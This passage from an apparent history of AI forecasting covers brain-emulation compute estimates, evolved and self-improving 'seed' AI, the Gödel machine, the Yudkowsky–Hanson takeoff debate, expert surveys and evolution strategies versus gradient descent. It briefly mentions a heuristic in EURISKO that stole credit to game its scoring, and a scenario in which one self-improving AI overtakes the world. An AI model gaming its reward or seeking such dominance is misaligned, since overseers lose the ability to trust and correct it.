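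Sandberg and Bostrom proposed starting with small animals. To test whether a scan preserves memories, they suggested training an animal such as a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation responds as the animal was trained to.

### How much computation a brain needs

The usual estimate multiplies the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the number of signals per second. Sandberg and Bostrom list Kurzweil's version from 1999:

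- 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each = 10¹⁴ connections
- 10¹⁴ connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

Another estimate on their list, by Dix, is also 10¹⁶. It assumes a tenth as many neurons, ten times as many connections per neuron and 100 cycles a second. The agreement gives the figure only limited support, because other writers used the same method with different inputs and got anything from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. The firing rate alone makes a large difference, since 10¹⁴ connections that each carry one signal a second need only about 10¹⁴ operations a second.

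Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina instead of counting synapses. The retina processes about a million small regions of an image ten times a second. He estimated from robot vision programs that each region takes about 100 instructions, which makes 10⁹ instructions a second. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

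AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasting, thought some of the published estimates were not credible even at a glance. It compared how fast brains and computers move information around a network. If brains have the same ratio of calculation to communication as computers, which AI Impacts had not investigated, they perform between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. K. Eric Drexler, quoted in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

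Moravec and Drexler estimated the computation needed to match what a brain does. Copying how the brain does it could take much more. The simple estimate assigns each connection one or two hundred operations a second. The roadmap's electrical model has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing about 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second. That is 10⁷ operations a second per compartment and 10²² for the whole brain, a million times the original figure.

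Sandberg and Bostrom described eleven levels of detail. The table shows five of them, with the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough computing power.

| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When neurons fire, and the state of 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
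| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | About 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteome | About 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought one of the first three rows would be enough. Two hoped a coarser model would work, and two thought early emulations might have to track the states or locations of protein complexes.

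The dates are based on computing power per dollar continuing to grow tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The fastest machine of 2008, Roadrunner, ran at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A spiking network needs 10¹⁸, a thousand times more. Three tenfold improvements at the supercomputer rate take 11 years, which gives 2019. Roadrunner cost about $100 million, so the supercomputer dates appear to be for a budget of that size. On the same trend, a $1 million machine would arrive about seven years later. The inputs listed for the spiking network multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the 10¹⁸ used for the 2019 date.

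These slips matter less than the choice of row, which can move the date by decades. The dates also account only for computing power, not for when scanning or neuroscience would be ready. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrical models are detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

### Blue Brain

The neuroscientist Henry Markram was much more optimistic. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, using an IBM supercomputer with about 8,000 processors. His team modelled a cortical column, a small cylinder of tissue containing about 10,000 neurons and 100 million synapses, from the outer layer of a rat's brain. Each model neuron had a realistic branching shape and many electrical compartments. In July 2009, Markram told a TED conference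 in Oxford that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his proposed Human Brain Project for major funding.

A human brain has roughly ten million times as many neurons as Markram's column. On the roadmap's faster trend, the computing power available at a fixed price grows about 500-fold in ten years and takes 26 years to grow ten-million-fold. To meet his date, Markram needed either a much larger budget, which could make up some of the difference, or a way of modelling neurons that took less computing power.

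Blue Brain also generated a typical column from measurements of many animals instead of copying a particular rat. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that this was normal for large simulations, which drew the differences between neurons at random instead of taking them from a scan. Such a model might reproduce the electrical rhythms of brain tissue and help neuroscientists test their ideas, but it would have none of the memories or skills of an individual animal.

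The number of neurons was also a poor measure of progress. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about as many as in a human brain, on just 27 processors. To save memory, his program generated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. This meant the network could not retain changes to its connections from learning, and one second of brain activity took 50 days to compute.

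### What the wiring leaves out

Critics doubted that a map of the brain's connections would be enough to predict its behaviour. The roundworm *C. elegans* already illustrated the problem. Biologists published a map of its 302 neurons in 1986, but by 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behaviour, probably because the cells are small and hard to study. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a much later post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that even a perfect scan is useless without a working model to run it.

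Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor in the cell membrane. They don't respond normally, although stimulation can switch them on, and they look the same as working synapses in an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom replied that technicians could stain each slice with fluorescent antibodies that attach to the receptor, photograph the slice, wash out the stain and repeat the process for other molecules before using the electron microscope. This would probably identify silent synapses, but neuroscientists already knew of more than 200 chemicals that adjust how neurons behave and were still finding new ones, so a complete scan might need many stains.

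Modellers could also try to infer what they couldn't see. Experiments with model neurons had shown that different combinations of ion channels can produce the same activity, which suggests that modellers don't need to measure every channel directly. But the working combinations are fairly isolated from one another, so a rough guess is unlikely to be good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed checking such inferences on tissue whose function scientists already knew, which would show early whether the method worked.

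Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and founder of a brain research institute, made a broader objection with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that simulating a brain would require knowing how its parts work together, just as simulating a bird's flight would require more than a complete diagram of its anatomy. They expected this knowledge to get harder to acquire as neuroscientists went deeper. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be that complicated, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times.

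Kurzweil's reply supports his own plan more than it supports emulation. A genome contains instructions for growing a brain, but not what an adult has learned. Copying a particular person still requires reading that from the synapses, but someone who only wants to build an intelligent machine could take the repeated patterns and train them on new experience.

Bostrom later predicted that emulation research would produce brain-inspired AI before it produced a working emulation. Hanson's comparison with porting software suggests otherwise, since engineers who know only how the small parts behave might learn nothing useful about intelligence. But an emulation also has to learn, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that without changes in its synapses it would be a severely confused mind that could form no lasting memories. The project would therefore have to discover the rules by which synapses change,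 which are what a designer of brain-inspired AI would most like to know. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that an efficient simulation of the cortex's circuits and learning rules might serve as a general learning system. They added that human-level AI could speed up neuroscience but would also remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating a brain.

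## 1990 to 2014: forecasts for evolved AI and self-improving seed AI

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, also wanted to build an artificial brain, but he planned to evolve it instead of copying a biological one. His CAM-Brain project began in 1993, and he promised a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001.

In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, a 1996 progress report, de Garis explained that the idea came from his thesis. He had evolved small neural networks that made a simulated four-legged animal called LIZZY walk, turn, peck and mate. Almost every network he tried to evolve worked, but each one he added slowed LIZZY down on his Macintosh screen, so he decided he needed special hardware to evolve them by the thousand.

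CAM-Brain grew its networks inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell keeps updating its state according to fixed rules about its neighbours. The process had four steps:

1. A genetic algorithm proposes a string of growth instructions, such as "extend", "turn left" or "split".
2. The instructions travel along a short trail of cells, and each takes effect when it reaches the end. The trails spread and branch, and they can form synapses where they collide.
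3. The finished trails carry signals as a neural network, and the computer scores the network's output.
4. The strings with the best scores become the parents of the next generation.

Only the strings evolved, and de Garis wrote the cells' rules by hand. A two-dimensional version had 11,000 rules, and he expected the three-dimensional version to need about 150,000. He thought the method would scale because the network's complexity doesn't matter as long as its score keeps rising, so people could build brains too complex for anyone to design or understand.

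Computing speed was the first obstacle. The group's existing machine would have needed 69 minutes to evolve one module, and about 500 days for the 10,000 modules of an insect-like brain. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) described a replacement built from reprogrammable chips that would evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in a second. The group had cut its target to at most 40 million neurons in 32,000 modules, and had reduced each signal to a single bit so that the model would fit on the chips. The first brain was supposed to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko.

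The modules they had evolved in software were much more modest. One had to output 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros, and evolution found a perfect solution in about 150 generations. Another produced 35 more ones when a line moved steadily across its input than when the input was random. The group called this "quite an achievement" and admitted they had no idea how the circuit did it.

A person also had to choose each module's job, test signals and connections. De Garis and colleagues calculated that four people would need two years to specify 32,000 modules at half an hour each. They expected designing the overall architecture to be the hardest part. Friedberg's group had run into the same limit in 1959.

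The machine was built, and a magazine article, *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, reports that the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records* listed it as the world's most complex artificial brain, with 74.5 million neurons. By then de Garis had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that had bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. He wrote a bitter, one-sided account of his time there, which the writer Damien Broderick reposted to a mailing list (Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*). At first, he says, the building's power often failed when someone switched the machine on. Then Starlab's chief executive did not pay the designer in full, and the designer turned the machine off over the internet. When Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, de Garis had seen his machine run for about a month. By 2002 he was predicting that quantum computers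 would make evolutionary algorithms redundant.

Because of the bankruptcy, nobody found out whether thousands of evolved modules could work together. But de Garis had also not explained how to choose 32,000 small tasks that would combine to produce a mind, and building a working machine would not have solved that problem.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

A more ambitious plan would let evolution find the architecture too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems on Earth. They counted neurons instead of animals, because a simulation has to run each animal's brain to find out how well it performs:

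- 10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly = 10²⁴ neurons
- ten times as many to allow for all other animals = 10²⁵ neurons
- a billion years of evolution squeezed into one year of computing = the equivalent of 10³⁴ neurons running at normal speed

A very abstract model might need only about one FLOP per second for each neuron, and a detailed electrical model might need 10¹⁰. The total is therefore between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom give the lower end as 10³¹, which appears to be a slip, since their own inputs multiply to 10³⁴.

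The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, reached 10¹⁶. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that computing power would grow tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years and reaching 10⁴⁴ nearly 190.

Engineers could take shortcuts. Besides selecting for intelligence directly, as Urban suggested, they could stop producing reliably lethal mutations and avoid the arms race between parasites and immune systems. They could set a series of increasingly hard tests and step in when the population gets stuck. They could also make the simulated world less deadly, since an animal that dies young gets little benefit from being able to learn. Many tests of ability would take far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life.

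Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether all this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Saving 25 would bring even the highest estimate down to 10¹⁹, a thousand times the power of the K computer, but saving only 5 would leave the lowest estimate at 10²⁹, which was far out of reach. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. They thought an abstract world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a faithful copy of nature, but if evolution does need realistic physics, the simulation would take vastly more computation. Using robots in the real world would avoid simulating physics, but they might need millions of years to repeat the important steps.

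Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough. They distinguished this plan from Chalmers's looser argument that engineers will probably succeed by some method because evolution did. The looser argument doesn't require an estimate of computing power, but it assumes that engineers can solve whatever evolution could. Someone who already expects engineers to solve even harder problems doesn't need the evidence from evolution.

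### Was evolution lucky?

Both arguments assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Bostrom had warned against inferring this from our own existence, but philosophers disagree about how much evidence our existence provides. Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the disagreement. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person gets a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten.

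Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are, so finding yourself in one of those rooms favours heads by 100 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours possibilities with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the evidence from your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

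The self-indication assumption strongly suggests that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. This would outweigh almost any biological evidence, which some people will consider a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like you, provided you start by giving that idea a probability above zero. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is almost no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we have to look for evidence that luck can't explain.

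One source of evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of us. Any observers would have to find intelligence in their own ancestry, but they would not necessarily find it in octopuses.

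This evidence covers only part of the route. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and the evolution of nervous systems may have been the lucky step. An octopus's brain might also be a dead end, just as a chess program can excel at chess without offering a path to general intelligence. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although this may be because humans wiped out their closest competitors.

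The timing of human evolution also gives some evidence of how many "hard steps" intelligence may have required, meaning steps that would each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Humans appeared when about 80% of Earth's habitable period had passed. If there were seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that completed them all would have done so as early as Earth did. With a hundred steps, the figure would be about two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

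The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. On planets where intelligence evolved, a step that normally takes ten billion years will have taken about as long, on average, as one that normally takes a trillion. So a single early step could have been extremely unlikely. This matters less for AI if that step was the origin of life or of complex cells, because engineers don't have to repeat it.

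Chalmers replied that he would be surprised if artificial evolution needed more complexity than people could reproduce within centuries. He was sympathetic to the self-indication assumption and agreed that the octopus evidence counted for something. But he now gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and treated emulation as the main reason to believe that AI is possible. This is compatible with his earlier preference for simulated evolution, because he had recommended it as a path to superintelligence. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that he wanted to run the simulated evolution in a sealed world.

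### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought designers could build general AI with far fewer resources than evolution needs. Evolution has no foresight, so each part of a complex organ has to be useful before the other parts exist. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) illustrates this with an imaginary eye that needs five independent genes. If each gene occurs in 20% of the population, only one animal in 3,125 has a complete eye, whereas a human designer can plan all five parts together.

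He concluded that AI would develop in the opposite order from humans. Our ancestors evolved complicated machinery for seeing, moving and remembering, and general intelligence came last. The idea behind seed AI is that a designer could start with crude versions of all the necessary parts, already connected into a complete but "imbecilic" mind. Whatever intelligence it had could then help build the rest.

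The design would still need many specialised parts. Yudkowsky thought AI had failed so far because researchers kept looking for a single principle behind intelligence, as physicists look for simple laws. He saw neural networks and genetic algorithms as symptoms of this habit. He thought they were popular because anyone could set them up with little preparation, and that they worked only on problems where small improvements led steadily towards a solution. He wrote that enthusiasts who compared early neural networks to the human brain should have compared them to an earthworm's at most. He had more respect for EURISKO's self-modifying heuristics and was surprised that almost nobody had reused them.

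This was a bet against the kind of system that now leads the field, which applies a fairly simple training method to an enormous amount of data. He could answer that a trained network may contain many specialised parts, but training produced those parts without a designer planning them.

Yudkowsky's version of seed AI suggests that a small team could make the breakthrough, because the field lacks the right design rather than a large workforce. It also suggests that modest hardware could be enough, since a good design might use computers much more efficiently than existing programs do. Finally, the takeoff could be sudden. A program too weak to improve its own design gets better only as fast as its programmers can work, but once it can do their job, each improvement may speed up the next. An outsider might therefore see little of interest until shortly before the program overtook people.

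Sceptics doubted that the self-improvement loop would keep going. Yampolskiy gave the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. The program now runs faster, but it has no new methods for speeding up programs. Yampolskiy considered it an open question whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

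### The Gödel machine

A program that rewrites itself could make itself worse. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, introduced in 2003, avoids this by changing its code only after proving that the change will help.

The machine starts with a method of acting in its environment, which can be crude. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the known properties of its environment, and the utility (a numerical measure of success) that it should maximise. While one part of the program acts, another searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now will give higher expected utility than continuing the search. If it finds one, the machine switches.

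The machine might find a better rewrite later if it keeps searching, so it won't accept a small gain if its axioms imply that waiting would be worth more. A rewrite can change any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. If the axioms define utility correctly, the rule would also reject a trick like the one EURISKO's credit-stealing heuristic used. If they define it incorrectly, the rewrites that the machine proves useful will serve the wrong goal.

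The name refers to Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine will therefore skip some useful rewrites because it can't prove they are useful. In practice, though, it would run out of time long before this mattered.

Yampolskiy classes the Gödel machine with brute-force methods that are optimal in theory but not feasible to run. Its proof search tries short proof-writing programs first and halves a program's share of the running time for every extra bit of length. Suppose a program needs one millisecond to write out the right proof. The search would take roughly 2²⁰ milliseconds, or 17 minutes, to find the proof if the program is 20 bits long, and about 36,000 years if it is 50 bits long, which is about six letters of text. Proving that one complicated program will outperform another in a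 messy environment would probably require a far longer program.

Shortcuts could reduce the search, but someone would still have to supply the axioms. Programmers almost always test whether a change makes a system more useful rather than proving that it will. According to Yampolskiy, the AI researchers Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson concluded that a self-programming system would also have to rely on experiments, because proofs of correctness were intractable. Experiments are much easier than proofs, but they can be misleading, so a system that relies on them loses the guarantee that made Schmidhuber's design attractive.

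### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about self-improvement on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. A later book collects the posts by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, including Carl Shulman and James Miller.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools, and asked whether investors should expect it to take over the economy. He compared it with Douglas Engelbart's group, which developed the computer mouse and other new ways of working with computers in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped his team would use these inventions to improve its own work. The inventions were important, but the group did not race ahead of everyone else, and most of the improvements it needed came from other people.

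Yudkowsky thought this comparison missed the essential difference. Engelbart's tools helped people who still had ordinary human brains, whereas an AI could improve its own mind. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces slightly more than one, the reaction grows. Likewise, if each improvement an AI makes leads to 0.99 further improvements of the same size, the process stops after about a hundred in total, but at 1.01 it never stops. Yudkowsky thought a steady, moderate pace would require an unlikely balance between the two.

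Hanson answered that a theory about minds rewriting themselves had no track record, and he preferred ideas that economists had tested on past growth. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry. He accepted that another such jump might make it double every month or faster, and considered brain emulation a likely cause. But the earlier jumps had spread across many groups, which traded and copied one another's methods. The two men therefore disagreed less about speed than about whether one project would leave everyone else behind.

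| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| How fast? | At some point an AI goes far beyond human ability in weeks or hours | Growth may become very fast, but across the economy as a whole |
| How local? | One project overtakes the rest of the world combined | Many projects stay within reach of one another because ideas and tools leak out or get sold |
| How much content? | A few insights into architecture matter most, and a good design acquires its own knowledge | Ability comes mainly from a large stock of knowledge, tools and small improvements that many people built up |
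| What evidence would support it? | A compact, general program suddenly beats systems that took years of specialised work | Leading systems get better through many separate contributions, and competitors catch up quickly |

Later evidence can test the last three rows more easily than the first. Yudkowsky predicted a jump only once an AI was good enough at AI design, so years of gradual progress before that point do not refute him. But if leading projects stay close together and depend heavily on knowledge that other people created, his picture becomes less plausible even before anyone builds such an AI. Yudkowsky and Hanson were still arguing about content in 2017, when Yudkowsky cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side and Hanson disagreed.

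### What experts expected

Two surveys asked researchers which methods would produce general AI. For *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on general AI. The survey had only 21 respondents, according to The Kurzweil Library's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). They estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, do as well as a third-grade pupil, produce Nobel-quality science and exceed human intelligence.

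AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives respondents' median dates for AI passing the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. A strong majority of respondents thought an "integrative design" that combined several methods was more likely to make a critical contribution than a narrower approach, such as neural networks or evolutionary learning alone. They also doubted that money would help much. Asked to imagine $100 billion in funding (or $1 billion in some copies, because of a typing error), they moved their dates by only a few years. Baum and colleagues found them especially sceptical of spending it on just a few approaches.

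Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed a larger sample for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they polled four groups: participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants at conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Of 549 people, 170 replied, including 29 of the hundred most-cited. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This differs somewhat from general AI because it is defined by jobs. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

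Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked from a list of those that might contribute most:

| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Methods currently unknown to anyone | 33% |
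| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29% |

The list did not include self-improvement. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets each got votes from more than a third of respondents, but respondents were not asked whether the three together would be enough. Emulation and evolution tied at 29%. Support for emulation varied unusually sharply between groups, from 46% among respondents from the general AI conferences to zero among the most-cited researchers.

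Attendees of general AI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey, and they probably expect human-level AI sooner than most people do. AI Impacts warns that several surveys of this kind seem likely to include too many people who expect it soon.

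## 2012 to 2019: gradient descent overtakes evolutionary search

In 2012, a neural network now called AlexNet won ImageNet, the best-known contest in computer vision. The organisers gave each team about 1.2 million photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories, then tested its program on new ones, allowing five guesses per photograph. AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

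*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters and 650,000 units. Five of its eight layers are convolutional, meaning their units apply the same small filters to different patches of the image, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each part of the image. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips designed for video games. On test images from the 2010 contest, the network's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and its top five guesses were all wrong 17.0% of the time. The 2012 entry did better partly because it averaged the answers of several networks.

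Little of this was new in principle, since backpropagation and convolutional networks both dated from the 1980s, but the team had far more labelled photographs and computing power than earlier researchers. AlexNet also learned its own feature detectors, which rival teams still designed by hand. The result mattered outside the contest because other researchers could reuse the method without inventing new features for each problem. Clune notes that learned systems soon replaced hand-designed ones in speech recognition and translation too. The old worry that gradient descent would get stuck also faded, because this rarely caused much trouble for large networks trained on labelled examples.

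### Why gradients beat mutation

In a simple network with a billion parameters, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so running the network once on one input (a forward pass) takes about 2 billion FLOP. Backpropagation computes two sets of slopes at each layer, one for the weights and one to pass back to the previous layer, so it takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. The total is about 6 billion FLOP, as much as three forward passes, and it yields a slope for each of the billion parameters.

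In a network with a billion parameters, testing a mutation takes one forward pass, or 2 billion FLOP, and yields one number, the new error. An evolutionary search can test three mutations with the computation needed for one round of backpropagation. Finding the slope of the error for every parameter by changing one parameter at a time would take a billion forward passes, or over 300 million times as much computation as backpropagation.

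Randomly changing every parameter at once makes little progress, because almost every direction in a billion-dimensional space barely changes the error. If a small step in the best direction lowers the error by 1 unit, a random step of the same length typically changes it by about 1/√1,000,000,000, or 0.00003 units, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. The best of a thousand random steps typically lowers it by only about 0.0001 units.

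Gradient descent has two requirements that evolutionary search doesn't. Every calculation between the parameters and the error must have a usable slope, which rules out on-off switches and choices such as how many layers to build. Each output also needs a useful error signal, like the one provided by the label on each ImageNet photograph. Games often meet neither requirement, because programmers usually can't compute slopes through the game itself and the score may arrive only after thousands of moves. Evolutionary search needs only the final score, so researchers who wanted to revive it looked mainly at games and simulated robots.

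### Evolution on thousands of processors

The most influential attempt came from OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, updated the method that Rechenberg and Schwefel had developed decades earlier. It repeats three steps:

1. Make many copies of the network and add different random noise to the parameters of each.
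2. Let each copy play a full episode, such as one game, and record its score.
3. Average the noise patterns, weighted by score, and move the original parameters in that direction.

Suppose there is only one parameter, and adding 0.1 to it gives a score of 5 while subtracting 0.1 gives 3. The score rises by 2 over a distance of 0.2, so the estimated slope is 10, and the parameter should go up. The method therefore estimates a gradient without backpropagation.

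The evolutionary method's main strength was that it could use many processors at once. If every processor can reproduce the others' random numbers, they need to exchange only their scores, not millions of slopes. On one 18-core machine, the method took about 11 hours to train a simulated humanoid to walk. On 1,440 cores, it took 10 minutes. Salimans and colleagues also trained networks on 51 Atari video games, for about an hour per game on 720 processors. Evolution did better on 23 games and worse on 28 than A3C, a gradient-based method that had trained for a day with about the same total computation.

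That was a good result, but matching A3C on most games took three to ten times as much play. Skipping backpropagation reduced the computation per game, which roughly made up for the extra play. Extra games are easy to generate in a simulator, but extra experience is much harder to collect with a real robot.

The number of parameters also turned out to be a poor guide to how hard a search is. If a simple model predicts house prices from ten facts about each house, entering every fact twice doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder. Salimans and colleagues got slightly better results with larger networks, so the comparison with a billion independent directions describes a bad case for evolution.

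Evolution even has an advantage in long games. A standard gradient-based method makes each move slightly random and, if the game goes well, makes all those moves more likely. Because this doesn't separate the good moves from the bad, which is Minsky's credit assignment problem again, the noise in the estimated gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of moves. Evolution strategies randomize the parameters once per game instead, so longer games don't add noise in this way. Programmers can reduce the problem for gradient-based methods by giving less weight to distant rewards, but this biases the gradient estimate when a move has lasting effects.

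Later that year, researchers at Uber tested a genetic algorithm that didn't estimate gradients at all (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017, *Deep Neuroevolution*). They kept a population of 1,000 networks, each with over 4 million parameters. In each generation they chose parents at random from the best performers, added noise to copies of them, and kept the single best network unchanged. They compared the algorithm on 13 Atari games with evolution strategies and two gradient-based methods, A3C and DQN. A3C scored best on four games, and the genetic algorithm, evolution strategies and DQN on three each. The table shows results for five of the games and includes a random search that generated networks and kept the best one.

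| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategies | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 3,790 | 1,099 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,850 | 1,197 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 503 |

The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days. The researchers estimated that DQN also used five times as much computation, although it needed only a fifth as many frames of play. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the A3C scores came from games that began at different points. The researchers also warned that they had too few runs to rank the methods on individual games.

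The last column shows that random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games, which makes these results harder to interpret. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving blocks of ice to build an igloo, random search found a network that performed the right sequence of 17 actions, entered the igloo and scored 3,620. The same network scored about 3,170 when the researchers varied the start of the game, so it had not just memorised a series of moves. Such and colleagues concluded that some Atari games were easier than they looked and that gradient-based methods were handling them badly. This is a weakness in those methods, but success on games that random search can partly solve is also weak evidence that evolution can produce general AI.

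On the simulated humanoid, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and still did slightly worse. But it could use older ideas from evolutionary research, such as novelty search, which ignores the score and rewards behaviour that differs from anything seen before. In a maze built so that moving straight towards the goal leads into a dead end, evolution strategies, the ordinary genetic algorithm, DQN and a close relative of A3C all got stuck, but the genetic algorithm with novelty search reached the goal. The result supports Stanley and Lehman's warning that selecting directly for a target can prevent a search from reaching it.

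### Evolving a network's design

Evolutionary search was more practical for choosing a network's structure. The number of layers and the connections between them change in discrete steps, so there is no gradient to follow. Mutation can still vary them, and gradient descent can then set the weights.

*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) started with 1,000 networks that had only one layer each and performed very badly. A computer repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and copied the other with a random change, such as an extra layer. It then trained the copy by backpropagation and returned it to the population. The search used 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and its best network got 94.6% right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The best network that people had designed scored 96.7%.

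Google's next attempt, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018), used evolution for a much narrower task. The researchers fixed the overall layout by hand and evolved only two small modules, which the network repeated many times. Each module had five steps, and each step applied an operation to each of two inputs and combined the results, so the search had only 40 choices to make. Each time the search added a new network, it deleted the oldest one instead of the worst. Training involves some luck, and under this rule a design that scored well by chance lasted only if its descendants also did well when trained from scratch.

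The search trained 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors in about seven days, or nearly four processor-hours per network. The winner, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved network to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet. With 87 million parameters, it classified 82.8% of images correctly on its first guess. The best hand-designed network of similar size scored 81.5%, and one designed by a reinforcement-learning search scored 82.7%. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A to 469 million parameters raised its score to 83.9%, a new record. That gain of 1.1 percentage points was nearly as large as the 1.3 points gained by replacing the best human design with an evolved one.

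The division of labour was also very lopsided. Evolution made 40 choices, and gradient descent set 469 million parameters.

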